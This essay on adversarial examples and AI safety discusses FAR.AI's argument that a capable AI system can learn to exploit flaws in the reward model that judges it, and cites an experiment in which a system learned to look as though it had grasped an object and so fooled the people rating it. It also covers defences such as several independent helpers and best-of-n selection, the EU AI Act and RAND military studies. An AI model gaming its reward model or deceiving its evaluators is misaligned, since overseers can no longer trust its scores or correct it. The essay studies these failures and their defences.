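One objection is that a system vulnerable to adversarial examples, such as one that mistakes noise for a cat, is too incompetent to be dangerous. FAR.AI agrees that the attacks are a reason to expect transformative AI later. But it argues that the danger comes from a capable main system that has learned to exploit the flaws of a vulnerable system judging it.

Another is that most errors don't matter. The essay's example is a self-driving car that earns 1 point for reaching its destination, loses 10 for crashing and, through a flaw in the reward model, earns 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers. An attacker with stickers can waste the passenger's time but can't make the car prefer a crash. A helper may therefore need to be reliable only about catastrophes, which could be much easier. The essay concedes this, and it is probably the most hopeful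 point in it.

Others regard adversarial attacks as an ordinary security problem, since all large programs have flaws and companies manage the risk with layers of protection. Gilmer and colleagues note that a voice assistant can announce every command it receives, and that a phone can check the depth and heat of a face as well as its picture. FAR.AI accepts that such measures could protect an advanced system from outsiders. For instance, developers could train the system on a computer with no network connection. But they can't isolate the system from a helper that is supposed to train it. FAR.AI also observes that software security has improved so much that most attackers can't find a serious flaw in a major operating system, whereas attacking a learned model is often "alarmingly easy".

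FAR.AI's argument also avoids most of the objections of 2018. It identifies an attacker with a reason to attack, the training process, and doesn't assume that the attacker is limited to small changes. But one of the old objections, that an attacker may have an easier method, still applies in a new form. A person who wants a car to miss a stop sign may find it easier to knock the sign down than to fool the camera. Similarly, a main system may find it easier to fool the people than the helper. In one experiment mentioned in the essay, a system learned to look as though it had grasped an object when it hadn't. Even a perfectly robust helper would not prevent this, because it copies the judgment of people who can be fooled.

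The argument is weakest where it moves from known cases to future ones. Gibberish is easy to spot, so developers can correct the reward model and continue. The argument holds only if exploits go unnoticed or arise faster than people can correct them. Its proponents think this is likely with more capable systems, but their evidence comes from weaker ones.

They suggest tolerating weak helpers as well as strengthening them. Developers could use several independent helpers of different kinds, so that an exploit has to work on all of them. Developers could also periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the corrected helper. The helper would then only need to keep the same exploit from working twice.

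Another option is to limit how hard the main system searches for a high score. It can produce a fixed number of answers in its usual way and let the helper pick the best. If one answer in 10,000 is gibberish that the helper overrates, a set of 16 answers will include it about 0.16 per cent of the time, and a set of 10,000 about 63 per cent of the time. Choosing from a small set gets much of the benefit of a good helper and seldom exposes the system to the helper's worst errors.

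Some readers will find nothing new in the paper, because safety researchers had discussed reward hacking for years, and Amodei and colleagues had already connected it with adversarial examples. The paper largely accepts this and claims to have brought several known problems under one heading. It also warns that if a reward model that nobody can exploit would solve much of adversarial robustness, then such a model is probably very hard to build, because so many people have already tried to solve adversarial robustness.

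### A small case of misalignment

In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues called adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". They mean that a network accepts as cats a vast number of images that no person would, which they infer from their measurements of dimension. Aligning an AI system with human values would also require good behaviour over an enormous range of inputs. Salvatore and colleagues warn that if researchers can't achieve that for ten kinds of small picture after more than a decade, it may be harder still for values.

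The comparison works as a warning about scale, but it is weaker as a claim that the two problems are the same. A classifier that labels random noise as a cat has learned the wrong concept of a cat, but it has no goal, and misalignment usually refers to a system's goals. A system could classify every input correctly and still have the wrong goal. FAR.AI's argument connects the two problems more directly, because in it one model's mistake gives another model the wrong goal.

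### Standards, law and defence

Official bodies, such as CERT/CC in 2020, have mostly treated the attacks as a security problem with consequences for safety. NIST's 2025 taxonomy provides standard names for the attacks but imposes no requirements. It includes the 2004 spam-filter studies as early instances, which places the start of the problem before deep learning.

The European Union has gone further and made protection a legal requirement. Article 15 of its 2024 AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and education. Their developers must, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article calls these inputs "adversarial examples or model evasion", combining the deep-learning term with the one from security research. Its wording is very close to the definition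 that Goodfellow and his colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, and neither requires the change to the input to be small.

The article sets no minimum for robust accuracy. Given how the best defences perform, a strict minimum might have ruled out many image classifiers. The requirement has not yet taken effect. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

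Military planners have their own reasons for concern, since their systems face determined opponents. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, at first played down the danger. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) observed that the academic literature makes most of the US Defense Department's AI systems seem to be in constant danger. They judged many attacks meant to hide objects from such systems infeasible in the field, because the attacker would need to know too much and would have no practical way to deliver the attack. They also pointed to proven techniques that don't involve adversarial attacks.

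On 29 September 2026 RAND's European arm published *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a study for the British Foreign Office. It considers what might follow if attacks on military systems or critical infrastructure succeeded. Because the study focuses on strategic stability, it examines how such attacks might affect escalation, trust between states, the credibility of their forces and the ability to tell who was responsible. RAND says that research and proposals for governing military AI have concentrated on systems that work as intended and have rarely considered what happens when someone disrupts them.

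The two studies are compatible, because the earlier one is about how easily an attacker could hide an object and the later one is about the consequences of any attack that disrupts, denies or manipulates a system. An attack that rarely works could still be dangerous if a government relied on the system and could not tell a malfunction from an act of war.
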